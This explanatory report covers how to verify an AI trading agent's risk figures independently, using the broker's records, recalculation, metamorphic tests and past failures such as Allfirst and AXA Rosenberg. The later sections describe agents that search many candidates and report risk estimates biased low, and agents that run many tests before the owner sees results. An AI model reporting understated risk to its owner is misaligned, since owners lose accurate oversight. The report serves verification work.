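The table sets the agent's record of the options book beside the broker's.

| Field | Agent's record | Broker's record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | −1,000 | −1,000 | Yes |
| Shares | 512 | 512 | Yes |
| Strike and expiry | $100, one month | $100, one month | Yes |
| Currency | US dollars | US dollars | Yes |
| Multiplier | Missing, treated as 1 | 100 | **No** |
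| Market value of the calls | −$2,303 | −$230,300 | **No** |

A checker can see the error directly in the multiplier field. The error also shows in the market value, because the broker has already applied the multiplier, and in the cash balance, because the account received about $230,300 for the calls, while the agent's version of the trade would have brought in $2,303. If a broker's data feed leaves out the multiplier, a checker can recover it by dividing the market value by the price times the number of contracts.

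Looking up each contract's multiplier is safer than assuming it is 100. A stock split or merger can change what an existing option delivers, and futures have their own multipliers. Token balances on a blockchain can be misread in a similar way, because the chain stores them as whole numbers and each token has its own number of decimal places.

The other terms can do as much damage:

- **Sign.** Suppose the book is correctly hedged, but the agent reads the 1,000 calls as bought instead of sold. It sees a delta of +102,300 and sells 102,300 shares to remove it. The real delta goes from zero to −102,300, so the account now loses about $102,300 if the stock rises by a dollar.
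- **Expiry.** An at-the-money option with longer to run has a smaller gamma. If the agent reads one month as one year, the VaR it reports for a delta-neutral book falls from $36,400 to about $10,500.
- **Currency.** London share prices are usually in pence. Reading pence as pounds produces an error of a factor of 100, the same size as the missing multiplier.

Limits can also contain unit errors. One strategy file in Zhang's system capped a position's weight at 12, meaning 12%, but the system expressed weights as decimals, so 0.2 meant 20%. Any real weight was below 12, so the cap could never take effect. The agent found this error in its own nightly review and the operator approved the correction, which suggests that self-review is worth having even though it ranks low as evidence.

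### Prices and volatilities

An agent's positions can match the broker's on every line and still give the wrong risk figure if the market data are old. Suppose the agent has hedged correctly with 51,150 shares and the stock then rises to $103, but the agent's price feed is stuck at $100. The agent still reports a delta near zero and a VaR of $36,400. At $103, each call has a delta of 0.7057 and a gamma of 0.0580, and the 2.326-standard-deviation move is $3.02.

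Actual delta = 51,150 − 0.7057 × 100,000 ≈ −19,420

Actual VaR = 19,420 × 3.02 + ½ × 5,796 × 3.02² ≈ $85,000

How old a price can safely be depends on the book. Over 90 seconds, this stock typically moves about 8 cents, which changes the book's delta by about 540 shares. Over an hour, it typically moves about 49 cents, which changes the delta by about 3,400 shares. Tian and colleagues checked whether agents kept to the cash and position limits they had set for themselves. They did not judge a case if the quotes were more than 90 seconds old for cryptocurrencies or 120 seconds old for stocks, and they required the buying and selling prices to be within 1% of each other. The team chose these thresholds itself and does not present them as an industry standard. In a smaller trial on stocks, it left 53 of the agents' 255 stated limits unjudged because the price data were missing or stale.

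Volatility needs more care, because nobody can observe it directly. Traders usually work it out from an option's market price, which requires option and stock prices from the same moment. If the option last traded when the stock was at $100 and the stock is now at $101, combining the old option price with the new stock price gives a volatility of about 15% instead of 20%. That cuts the reported VaR by roughly a quarter. This error is especially likely with options that trade rarely.

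The checker also has to establish who supplied the data, because even a price that is seconds old is useless as a check if it came from the agent.

### When the checker reads the agent's file

Suppose the owner of the options book buys a first-rate pricing system and loads the positions from the agent's file. The file has no multiplier, so the new system also returns a delta near zero and a VaR of $364. Different people wrote the two systems, but the results match to the dollar because both use the same wrong input. Taking the quantities from the broker would not help if the multiplier still came from the agent's file.

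Allfirst, a Baltimore subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, made this mistake with a human trader, John Rusnak, and lost $691 million through his currency trading. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) explains how his VaR stayed within its limit on paper. An employee in risk control was supposed to check the figure independently, but her spreadsheet drew data from Rusnak's own computer. The data included trades that he falsely claimed to have made late in the day. They made his position look smaller, but he had not entered them in the bank's trading system.

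AIB's finance staff later found such trades on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. Rusnak sometimes left the same one in place for three days in a row. Nobody looked for each late trade in the next day's records, which would have exposed the scheme. He seldom appeared to exceed his VaR limit of $1.55 million, but his real positions exceeded it by wide margins.

He also invented pairs of options whose premiums cancelled out. One option in each pair expired the same day and dropped out of sight, and the other looked like a valuable asset and a hedge. Because no net cash changed hands, the kind of cash comparison that exposes the missing multiplier would have found nothing, but asking the supposed counterparties to confirm the trades would have exposed them. Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade, but an employee had stopped confirming these pairs, which would have meant calling Asia in the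 middle of the night.

The exchange rates that Allfirst used to verify Rusnak's daily positions also came from Rusnak, according to WatersTechnology's *Allfirst's Rusnak Manipulated Reuters Data*.

Rusnak was committing fraud, but an agent that drops a multiplier may not be hiding anything. The check fails the same way in both cases, so a checker doesn't need to determine intent before insisting on outside data.

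### Trading on a corrupted ledger

A wrong record of positions also affects what the agent does next. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had a false view of their own holdings while the true record stayed intact. Each agent traded US stocks in a simulated $5,000 account using one month of past prices.

With a false view of its holdings, one agent let its largest position reach 100% of the portfolio, and the account lost about 61%. With a correct view, the same agent had gained 0.91%. Another agent gained more with the false view, 9.83% instead of 7.81%, but its largest position reached 63% of the portfolio instead of 39%. An owner who watched only that agent's returns would have missed the increase in concentration.

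Yan and colleagues conclude that small distortions can grow into large losses "without triggering conventional safeguards". The simulator probably made the loss larger, because the losing agent's positions averaged more than six times its capital, and a real broker would normally have intervened under its margin rules well before that. But the broker would be working from its own records, an advantage that a safeguard relying on the agent's ledger would not have.

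### Accept, reject or abstain

A checker also needs a rule for missing evidence. FinVerify, the system Guan and colleagues built after sorting the 190 errors, can return one of three verdicts. A language model first extracts each number in an answer, with its period, its unit and an exact quotation from the source. Ordinary code discards any quotation that does not appear in the source or does not contain the number. Fixed rules then determine which checks apply, and code runs them.

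- **Reject** if a check proves a violation.
- **Abstain** if there is no proven violation but a required check lacks evidence.
- **Accept** only if every check that applies has passed.

One answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, which was the correct sum of four figures from the filing. But the company's filed formula has five components, and the answer left out inventory of $4,804 million. FinVerify rejected the answer because the correct total was $13,750 million. A check that starts from an agent's list of positions can similarly miss a position the agent left out, even if every listed position is correct.

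Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an AI judge, which reads the question, evidence and answer and gives a verdict. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 357 agent answers, of which 167 were right. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Abstentions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
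| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% |
| AI judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% |
| No check | 167 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 46.8% |

FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also accepted only 41% of the right ones, and almost a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. The comparison also favours FinVerify, because its categories came from the same 190 wrong answers used in this test and it had access to tables from the filings that the judge was not given.

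FinVerify did much better on a set of 600 questions about figures that companies had filed in a standard machine-readable form. It accepted 484 right answers and one wrong one, a precision of 99.8%. The judge was nearly as precise, at 98.4%, but it rejected 247 right answers, while FinVerify rejected 17.

A broker's list of positions is more like those standardised figures than the text of an annual report, so the same three rules might work well on a trading account. On the options book, the multiplier of 100 in the broker's record would lead to a rejection. If the broker connection were down or a quote were past its age limit, the result would be an abstention, and the owner would get no VaR figure until the data came back. Nobody has measured how well this would work. Ren and colleagues found no study that plants known errors in an agent's book and then reconciles it with the broker's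 records or a blockchain.

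## Recalculating the risk independently

Once the positions match the broker's records, the checker can recalculate the risk and compare the result with the agent's figure. On the options book, almost any recalculation from the broker's record exposes the missing multiplier, because it gives about $178,000 where the agent reported $364. Smaller errors are harder to catch, because a gap between two figures may not mean that either is wrong. Sound methods can differ by a few percent on a simple book, and banks that calculate the risk of identical portfolios differ by far more. Two figures that agree can also both be wrong, because people and AI models working separately often make the same errors.

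### The procedure

An independent recalculation has four steps:

1. Choose a second method, and write down the confidence level, the time horizon and the source of the volatility. A one-day 99% VaR and a ten-day VaR will differ even if nobody has made a mistake.
2. Feed it the positions, contract terms and prices that the checker has already reconciled with outside records.
3. Set a tolerance, the largest gap that needs no explanation, before looking at the agent's figure.
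4. Investigate any gap above the tolerance, and rely on the larger figure until someone has explained the difference.

Reviewers have to set the tolerance before they compare the two results, because it is easy to explain away a gap they have already seen. They might decide that volatility has moved or that the two systems use slightly different prices. Such explanations are often true, which makes them hard to reject when they are false.

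To find the cause of a gap, the checker can start from the agent's inputs and replace them one at a time with verified ones. For the options book, replacing the stock price or the volatility doesn't change the VaR, because the agent had both right. Correcting the number of shares underlying the calls from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the VaR from $364 to $178,100.

### Four ways to calculate it again

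The easiest full recalculation uses the same formula in new code. For the options book, this means computing delta and gamma again and applying them to a bad day's price move. New code catches typing errors, wrong units inside the agent's program and figures the model miscopied, but it repeats every weakness of the formula.

Full revaluation means repricing each option at the new stock price, as in the earlier check on the delta and gamma figures. On the correctly hedged book, this gives a one-day 99% VaR of about $35,500, compared with $36,400 from delta and gamma. The gap grows with the size of the move. Over ten days, without rehedging and ignoring time decay, full revaluation gives about $290,000, compared with $364,000 from delta and gamma.

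A simulation reprices the book on thousands of randomly generated days, or on real days from the past. Past returns can show that the stock has fatter tails than a normal distribution, which neither of the faster methods can do. But simulations add sampling error, because the result depends on which days are drawn. The standard error of the correctly hedged book's VaR is about 2.7%, or just under $1,000, with 10,000 simulated days, and about 8% with 1,000. A year of past returns has only two or three days in its worst 1%.

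The simplest option is a bound that someone can work out on paper. A call can never gain more than the stock does, so each of the 100,000 calls loses the seller at most $2.931 on the relevant bad day. The 512 shares offset a little of that:

Most the account can lose = (100,000 − 512) × $2.931 ≈ $292,000

If the owner can afford to lose $292,000, a more exact figure may not be worth much. A ceiling cannot show that a low figure is wrong, though, and for that the checker needs a floor. A call's price rises faster as the stock climbs, so on a rise the seller loses at least delta times the move:

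Least the account loses on that day = 50,639 × $2.931 ≈ $148,400

The reported $364 is impossible. A checker without a pricing library could get almost the same answer by remembering that an at-the-money call has a delta of about one half.

| Method | What it takes | VaR of the actual account | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula, new code | A few lines of code | $178,100 | Weaknesses of the formula, such as large moves |
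| Full revaluation | A pricing library | $177,100 | Wrong assumptions about volatility and tails |
| Simulation, 10,000 normal days | A pricing library and more computing | About $177,000, with a standard error of $3,300 | Events unlike the simulated days |
| Simple bounds | Pencil and paper | Between $148,400 and $292,000 | Any error too small to leave the range |

All four methods catch the missing multiplier because they use the broker's contract terms. The choice of method matters for errors of 5% or 50%, but for hundredfold errors, an owner with no risk department gets most of the benefit from the method in the last row.

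### Tests that need no right answer

A checker can also test the agent's system without knowing the correct risk. Some relationships between inputs and outputs must hold whatever the correct risk is, so the checker changes the inputs in a known way and sees whether the output changes as it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

If every position doubles, VaR should double. A system that reported variance instead of a loss would fail this check, because variance quadruples. The check ignores liquidity. Selling a large holding can push the price down and make the real loss more than double.

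If a position changes from sold to bought, its delta should keep its size and change its sign. Checking this catches code that drops a minus sign. The test doesn't work for the VaR of a hedged options book, because a buyer of calls gains from large moves and loses mostly from time decay.

If the stock price rises by one cent, the value of the calls should change by delta times one cent. A system would fail this check if it measured time in days when it calculated the price and in years when it calculated delta.

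Put–call parity ties the price of a call to the price of a put with the same strike and expiry. Buying the call and selling the put gives the same result as buying the stock for the strike price on the expiry date. With no interest or dividends:

Call price − put price = stock price − strike

The table shows the results when a checker runs these tests on the agent's version of the options book, which still lacks the multiplier. The last row shows a fifth test, which combines options with shares.

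| Test | A correct system | The agent's system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every position | VaR doubles | $364 becomes $728 | Pass |
| Buy the calls instead of selling them | Delta changes sign | −511.5 becomes +511.5 | Pass |
| Raise the stock price by one cent | The calls lose delta × $0.01 | $5.12 expected, $5.12 lost | Pass |
| Put–call parity at a $100 strike | Call − put = $0 | $2.30 − $2.30 = $0 | Pass |
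| Buy one call contract, sell one put contract, sell 100 shares | Delta is 0 | Delta is −99 | **Fail** |

The agent's system passes the four standard tests because the missing multiplier would scale everything in the options calculation equally. A result that should double still doubles when both values are wrong by the same factor, and put-call parity relates prices per share, which don't depend on the multiplier.

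The fifth test fails because it uses a fact from outside the calculation. One call contract bought and one put contract sold together behave like 100 shares, so selling 100 real shares should leave no risk, but the agent's system treats the pair as a single share. Whoever writes the test has to know that a standard contract covers 100 shares, and an AI model that left the multiplier out of its risk code might also leave it out of the test.

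These tests need little enough computation to run after every change to the agent's code. They are good at finding internally inconsistent calculations, but they can find a calculation that is consistently wrong only if at least one test connects two parts of the book that use different units.

### AXA Rosenberg

The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that a mismatch between two units of measurement cost clients of AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative fund manager, about $217 million (*In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*, 2011). The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. AXA Rosenberg's system was ordinary software, but it is a close precedent for an AI agent because it chose investments "largely without human interaction".

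The system had three parts. The first estimated which stocks were attractive. The second, a risk model, estimated each stock's own risk and "common factor" risks, which affect many stocks together, such as exposure to the oil industry or to one country. The third, an optimiser, then weighed expected return against risk and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model sent their figures as decimals and others as percentages. The optimiser had to convert the decimals to percentages before combining the figures, but the new code failed to do so. As a result, the optimiser gave common factor risks far too little weight, and the SEC found that the error had effectively removed them.

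The order doesn't give the formula, but an invented portfolio shows how this can happen. Suppose its common factor risk is 4% a year and its stock-specific risk is 3%, and the two are independent:

Correct total risk = √(4² + 3²) = 5%

Total risk with the factor figure left as a decimal = √(0.04² + 3²) ≈ 3.0003%

The second figure looks like a plausible risk for a stock portfolio. It also passes the doubling test, since doubling every position gives 6.0005%.

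A better test would have changed only the common factor risk. If it doubles from 4% to 8%, total risk should rise from 5% to 8.5%. In the faulty version, total risk rises only from 3.0003% to 3.0011%. A tester could see that this is wrong without knowing the portfolio's true risk, because doubling an important input barely changes the result. The test has to include the optimiser, because the error was in the link between the risk model and the optimiser, and the risk model could have passed on its own.

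The firm tested the new risk model and ran simulations before using it, but the simulations missed the error, and no independent reviewer checked the linking code. *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011), a memo on the case by the law firm Cadwalader, points out the difference between testing the model and checking the programmers' work.

Clients were the first to notice the effects. They complained that their portfolios were performing badly and held too much of certain industries, which the common factor risks should have limited. In June 2009, an employee working on the next risk model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. This comparison amounted to an independent recalculation, but it was unplanned and more than two years late.

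The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but the firm's co-founder and chairman, Barr Rosenberg, told the people who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the new model, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). A separate team in London was investigating the clients' complaints and was close to finding the cause. Staff admitted the error to that team in early September. Later that month the investment committee approved the correction, though some members didn't know it was correcting an error. In October, Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

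The firm fixed its American portfolios in September 2009 and the rest by early November. Its global chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reports that the firm, in its letter to clients, called the effect on performance extremely difficult to determine.

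The total of $216,806,864 is an estimate by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, which calculated, month by month, how much extra common factor exposure each portfolio might have carried and what that exposure had cost. It found losses in 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios. The firms repaid the full sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry.

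The case also raised the question of who should check the calculations. aiCIO's *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch* (2011) quotes the SEC's head of enforcement complaining that quantitative managers often "leave oversight to a few sophisticated programmers". Cadwalader doubted that compliance staff had the skills to help develop such models. Both concerns are reasonable, so the person who recalculates the risk has to be able to program and be free to report a discrepancy to someone other than the model's owner. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the error could program but was not free to report it in this way.

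### Keeping the arithmetic out of the language model

The AXA Rosenberg optimiser produced an answer even though its inputs were on different scales. A system that stops in such cases instead of calculating can make a recalculation safer. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) tested such a system in *VerifiQuant* on financial questions with a single numerical answer.

VerifiQuant has a library of 250 "contracts", each covering one family of formulas. A contract states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, what range they must fall in and which conventions could be ambiguous. It also contains the code that does the calculation. When a question arrives, the system goes through these steps:

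1. A language model picks a contract, or stops if none applies or the request is too vague.
2. The model matches numbers in the question to the contract's inputs.
3. Ordinary code checks that no required input is missing and that each value is within its allowed range.
4. The model decides whether the question leaves a convention open, such as whether a rate is a decimal or a percentage. If the answer depends on it, the system asks.
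5. The contract's own code calculates the answer.

In the loan contract, for instance, the interest rate is a decimal, so 6% should appear as 0.06. If the model enters 6, the range check stops the calculation. A rate below 1 could still be a percentage, so the contract requires the system to ask for clarification when the question is ambiguous. A similar check between AXA Rosenberg's risk model and its optimiser might have prevented the error.

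The researchers built 80 trap questions with no single valid answer by taking well-posed questions and removing an input, inserting an impossible value, leaving a convention open or asking for something outside the task. They compared VerifiQuant with a model that found the same contracts but wrote its own program. One version of this model received no warning, and another had the full list of checks in its prompt. A third version worked through the contract's checks step by step in text, but still wrote its own program. All four systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns cover 250 well-posed questions.

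| System | Traps answered with a number | Ordinary questions answered | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a program | 48.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| The same, with all checks in one prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Checks one step at a time, as text | 8.8% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

VerifiQuant cut the share of wrongly issued numbers from 27.5% to 10.4%, but left 16% of the ordinary questions unanswered. The reduction came from going through each contract's checks one at a time, since the text-only version did about as well on the traps. Running the contract's own code mainly helped the system answer more ordinary questions, because programs the model wrote often failed to run.

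Most of the improvement was on traps that left a convention open, where the single-prompt version issued a number 80% of the time and VerifiQuant 22%. When an input was missing, the single-prompt version never issued a number. VerifiQuant did not reduce silent errors on ordinary questions, where it gave a wrong number 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the single-prompt version.

The traps also suit VerifiQuant, because the researchers derived them from its own contracts. Five people with finance training labelled 80 questions without seeing the system, and judged that 46 of them should not be answered with a number. VerifiQuant wrongly gave a number on 4 of those 46, and the single-prompt version on 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VerifiQuant also answered only 7 of the 34 questions that the panel considered answerable, mostly because the library had no suitable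 contract. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap on the traps narrowed to 22.1% against 10.4%. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap might now be even smaller.

One flaw in the test matters for the options book. Two of the traps removed a share count for which the contract had a default of 100, the number of shares a standard option covers. VerifiQuant used the default and got the right answer, but the test scored this as a failure. A system like this could therefore fill in a missing multiplier correctly, but it would also use 100 for an option whose terms had changed after a merger, when 100 may be wrong. With a default of 1, it would reproduce the agent's figure of $364.

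Ko and colleagues also say that VerifiQuant doesn't check where a number came from. If an agent enters 1,000 shares where the account has 100,000, the calculation goes ahead because the value is within any sensible range. Language models also wrote the 250 contracts in advance, but people can at least review a fixed contract once and reuse it. They can't do that when a model writes a new program for each question.

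### How independent is a second calculation?

A second calculation is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's. In the 1980s, engineers who built safety-critical software hoped to achieve this by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that idea.

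Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right.

But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other.

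They thought different people made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard, not because of the specification. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures.

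AI coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected from independent mistakes. Many agents made the same geometric error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

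A vote among three programs still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removes a mistake unless at least two of the three programs share it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting among programs remains when their failures overlap. They used twelve mostly older or smaller models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking the model to think step by step or to be unconventional barely helped. Failures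 overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. In a risk system, the equivalent might be an option on the day it expires.

Models also share errors outside programming:

- On questions of Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
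- On numerical forecasts, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second one may be less help in finding those that remain.
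- In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model failed on some open-ended problems, which no vote can repair. This almost never happened on multiple-choice questions. A VaR calculation is open-ended.

None of these studies measured shared errors in risk calculations, but an example shows how much they could matter. Suppose an agent and a second model are each wrong 10% of the time and, as a worst case, give the same wrong number whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and 1.2% of those agreed answers are wrong. If the second model is also wrong on half of the agent's mistakes, 5.6% of the agreed answers are wrong. Agreement still makes the agent's number more reliable, but much less so than if the errors were independent.

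The Colombian result is also a reason to treat disagreement as a warning rather than settle it by a vote, since a vote among 15 models overrules a correct minority. If one calculation gives $178,000 and two give $364, the owner should find out why before trading again.

The most independent check on an agent's risk figure is probably to recalculate it with an established pricing library that people wrote and many firms have used, taking the positions and contract terms from the broker. A second AI model is a weaker check, and the same model with a different prompt is weaker still.

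### How close is close enough?

Banks provide the best evidence of how much serious risk models differ. Each year European supervisors give banks the same imaginary portfolios and collect the banks' results. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries, including every EU bank approved to use its own market-risk model.

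The EBA measures dispersion by comparing the bank a quarter of the way up the ranking with the bank three quarters of the way up:

Dispersion = (upper quartile − lower quartile) ÷ (upper quartile + lower quartile)

An average dispersion of 14% means the upper bank's figure is about 1.33 times the lower bank's (1.14 ÷ 0.86). Half of the banks lie outside that range.

| Figure | Average dispersion | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile |
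|---|---|---|
| Market value, equity instruments | 2% | 1.04 |
| Market value, commodity instruments | 14% | 1.33 |
| VaR, all portfolios | 14% | 1.33 |
| VaR, equity portfolios | 17.6% | 1.43 |
| Stressed VaR | 27% | 1.74 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 2.51 |

Stressed VaR uses data from a period of market turmoil, and each bank chooses its own period. The incremental risk charge covers defaults and credit downgrades over a year at 99.9% confidence, so there is very little data to test it against. The banks agree much more closely on the current value of most instruments than on the potential losses.

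Part of the spread comes from legitimate choices: banks may use different amounts of past data, give recent days more weight or model different sources of risk. When the EBA itself calculated VaR from the banks' daily gains and losses, using one method for all of them, the figures were usually closer together but still differed. The published spread also leaves out extreme values, and supervisors can ask a bank to correct a suspicious price before the bank calculates any risk.

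Some of the gaps arose because banks misunderstood the position. In the 2024 exercise, the average dispersion of market values for currency instruments was 19%. After the EBA clarified how banks should record currency forwards, the dispersion fell to 3%. Supervisors look at prices before VaR, and a checker can do the same. If two systems give different values for a listed option today, comparing their forecasts of its losses is of little use.

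The options book shows why one tolerance can't fit every method. The banks report a ten-day VaR, which the rules let them either calculate directly or estimate by multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten. The two methods nearly agree for plain stock, but for the correctly hedged options book the shortcut gives about $112,000, while full revaluation over ten days gives about $290,000 if the agent doesn't adjust the hedge. The loss grows with the square of the move, so it rises much faster than the shortcut's estimate. The checker should settle the method first instead of choosing a tolerance wide enough to cover both figures.

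A checker might start with tolerances like these for one-day figures on this book. They follow from the arithmetic above and the banks' results, but no regulator prescribes them.

| Comparison | Gap to expect | Possible tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Price and delta, same formula and inputs | Rounding | 0.1% |
| VaR from delta and gamma, against full revaluation | 2.5% | 5% |
| VaR from full revaluation, against 10,000 simulated days | Standard error of 2.7% | 8% |
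| VaR from a normal distribution, against past returns | Tens of percent | 40% |

A comparison with a wide tolerance can hide a serious mistake. As in the earlier example of an old option price, using a volatility of 15% instead of 20% cuts the reported VaR by about a quarter, which is well within a 40% tolerance. But with the stock at $100, the agent's formula then values each call at $1.73, while the market price is $2.30. A checker who compares prices first will find the error before reaching the VaR.

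## When the agent picks the positions its model underestimates

A risk model can be accurate on average and still understate the risk of the positions an agent chooses. Every estimate contains error, and an agent that searches for low-risk positions tends to pick ones whose risk the model has underestimated. An independent recalculation from the same price history won't reveal the problem, because the error lies in the sample of past prices that both calculations use.

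### One hundred books with the same risk

Suppose the agent can hedge its 1,000 calls in 100 different ways, and every resulting book has a true one-day VaR of $36,400. The agent estimates each VaR with a standard error of 10%, or $3,640, and keeps the book with the lowest estimate. A checker can find how far off that estimate will be with an approximation for the luckiest of n independent draws, which *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applies to searches by AI agents. The approximation uses z(p), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

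Luckiest of n draws ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/n) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718n))

For n = 100, this gives about 2.5 standard errors.

Lowest estimate ≈ $36,400 − 2.5 × $3,640 = $27,300

The reported VaR is 25% too low, although the 100 estimates are right on average. Most of that bias is already present with ten candidates, when it is about 15%, and it reaches only about 32% with a thousand.

*Second Order Risk* (Shepard 2009) shows the effect with two assets, each with a true volatility of 10%. A manager who observes ten returns on each and buys the one that looks safer forecasts a volatility of 8.7% on average. A passive investor who always buys the first asset also makes errors, but without this bias. In half of the trials the manager and the passive investor hold the same asset and have seen the same returns, yet the manager should raise the forecast and the passive investor should not. A checker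 therefore needs to know how the agent chose a position as well as what the position is.

An AI agent can cause this bias without a formal optimiser. Gençay's *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) points out that an agent which proposes, tests and revises strategies may run dozens of tests before its owner sees any results.

### The minimum-variance portfolio

An optimiser searches over every combination of assets, so it has many more errors to exploit. The standard example is the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of N assets with the lowest estimated variance. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, S its estimate from T days of returns, and **1** a column of N ones. A prime denotes the transpose.

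Weights: w = S⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**′S⁻¹**1**)

Predicted variance: w′Sw = 1 ÷ (**1**′S⁻¹**1**)

Realised variance: w′Σw = (**1**′S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹**1**) ÷ (**1**′S⁻¹**1**)²

Realised ÷ predicted = (**1**′S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹**1**) ÷ (**1**′S⁻¹**1**)

S is right on average, but its inverse is too large on average. The same happens with single numbers: 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, while their inverses, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33. If returns are independent and normal, S follows a known distribution, the Wishart distribution, and for large N and T:

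Average of S⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹ ÷ (1 − N/T)

Average of S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹ ÷ (1 − N/T)³

Dividing the second by the first gives the result:

Realised variance ÷ predicted variance ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − N/T)²

Shepard derives the formula this way for a slightly more general portfolio. Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, had derived the same ratio from the distribution of the matrix's eigenvalues.

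With 100 assets and 250 days, realised variance is about 2.78 times the forecast and realised volatility about 1.67 times. If the best possible portfolio has a volatility of 10%, the optimiser will report about 7.7%, but the account's realised volatility will be about 12.9%. The gap grows without limit as the number of assets approaches the number of days. Once there are more assets than days, the optimiser can find a mix that did not move in the sample. *Zero Variance Portfolio* (2026) studies this case separately.

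The formula assumes that the covariances stay constant, that each day counts equally and that the agent may sell any asset short. A ban on short selling would probably reduce the bias, because the optimiser would have fewer ways to offset one asset with another. Fat tails and changing markets make the bias worse.

Pafka and Kondor tested the formula on simulated returns, then on four groups of 100 large American stocks from 1991 to 1996.

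| Data | Assets | Days | Volatility ratio, formula | Volatility ratio, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 500 | 3,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Simulated | 500 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Simulated | 500 | 750 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Real stocks, optimised on the first half of the period and tested on the second | 100 | 600 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Real stocks, optimised and tested on alternate days | 100 | 600 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

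Alternating days between the two samples gives both the same market conditions, and the ratio then falls almost to the formula's value. So the rest of the gap in the fourth row probably comes from changes in volatility over time. The bias disappeared for portfolios with fixed weights. With 100 simulated assets and only 100 days of data, the estimated risk of an equally weighted portfolio was correct on average and within about 7% of the true value in a typical trial, although the same data would be useless for an optimiser.

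Professional risk models reduce the problem by explaining returns with a small number of common factors, so K, the number of factors, replaces N in the formula. In Shepard's example of 50 factors and 200 observations, the risk forecast still needs to be raised by about a third. In a test on 500 optimised portfolios, using a commercial model of global stocks and 156 weeks of data, the uncorrected forecasts were only about half of the true risk.

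More data will not help if the model leaves out a risk. Shepard describes a manager who picks cheap stocks by their earnings while the risk model measures cheapness by book value. The optimiser can then build a large position in the difference between the two definitions, and the model will show no common risk in that position. AXA Rosenberg's optimiser, which almost ignored common factor risks, had a similar weakness.

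### What a VaR cap rewards

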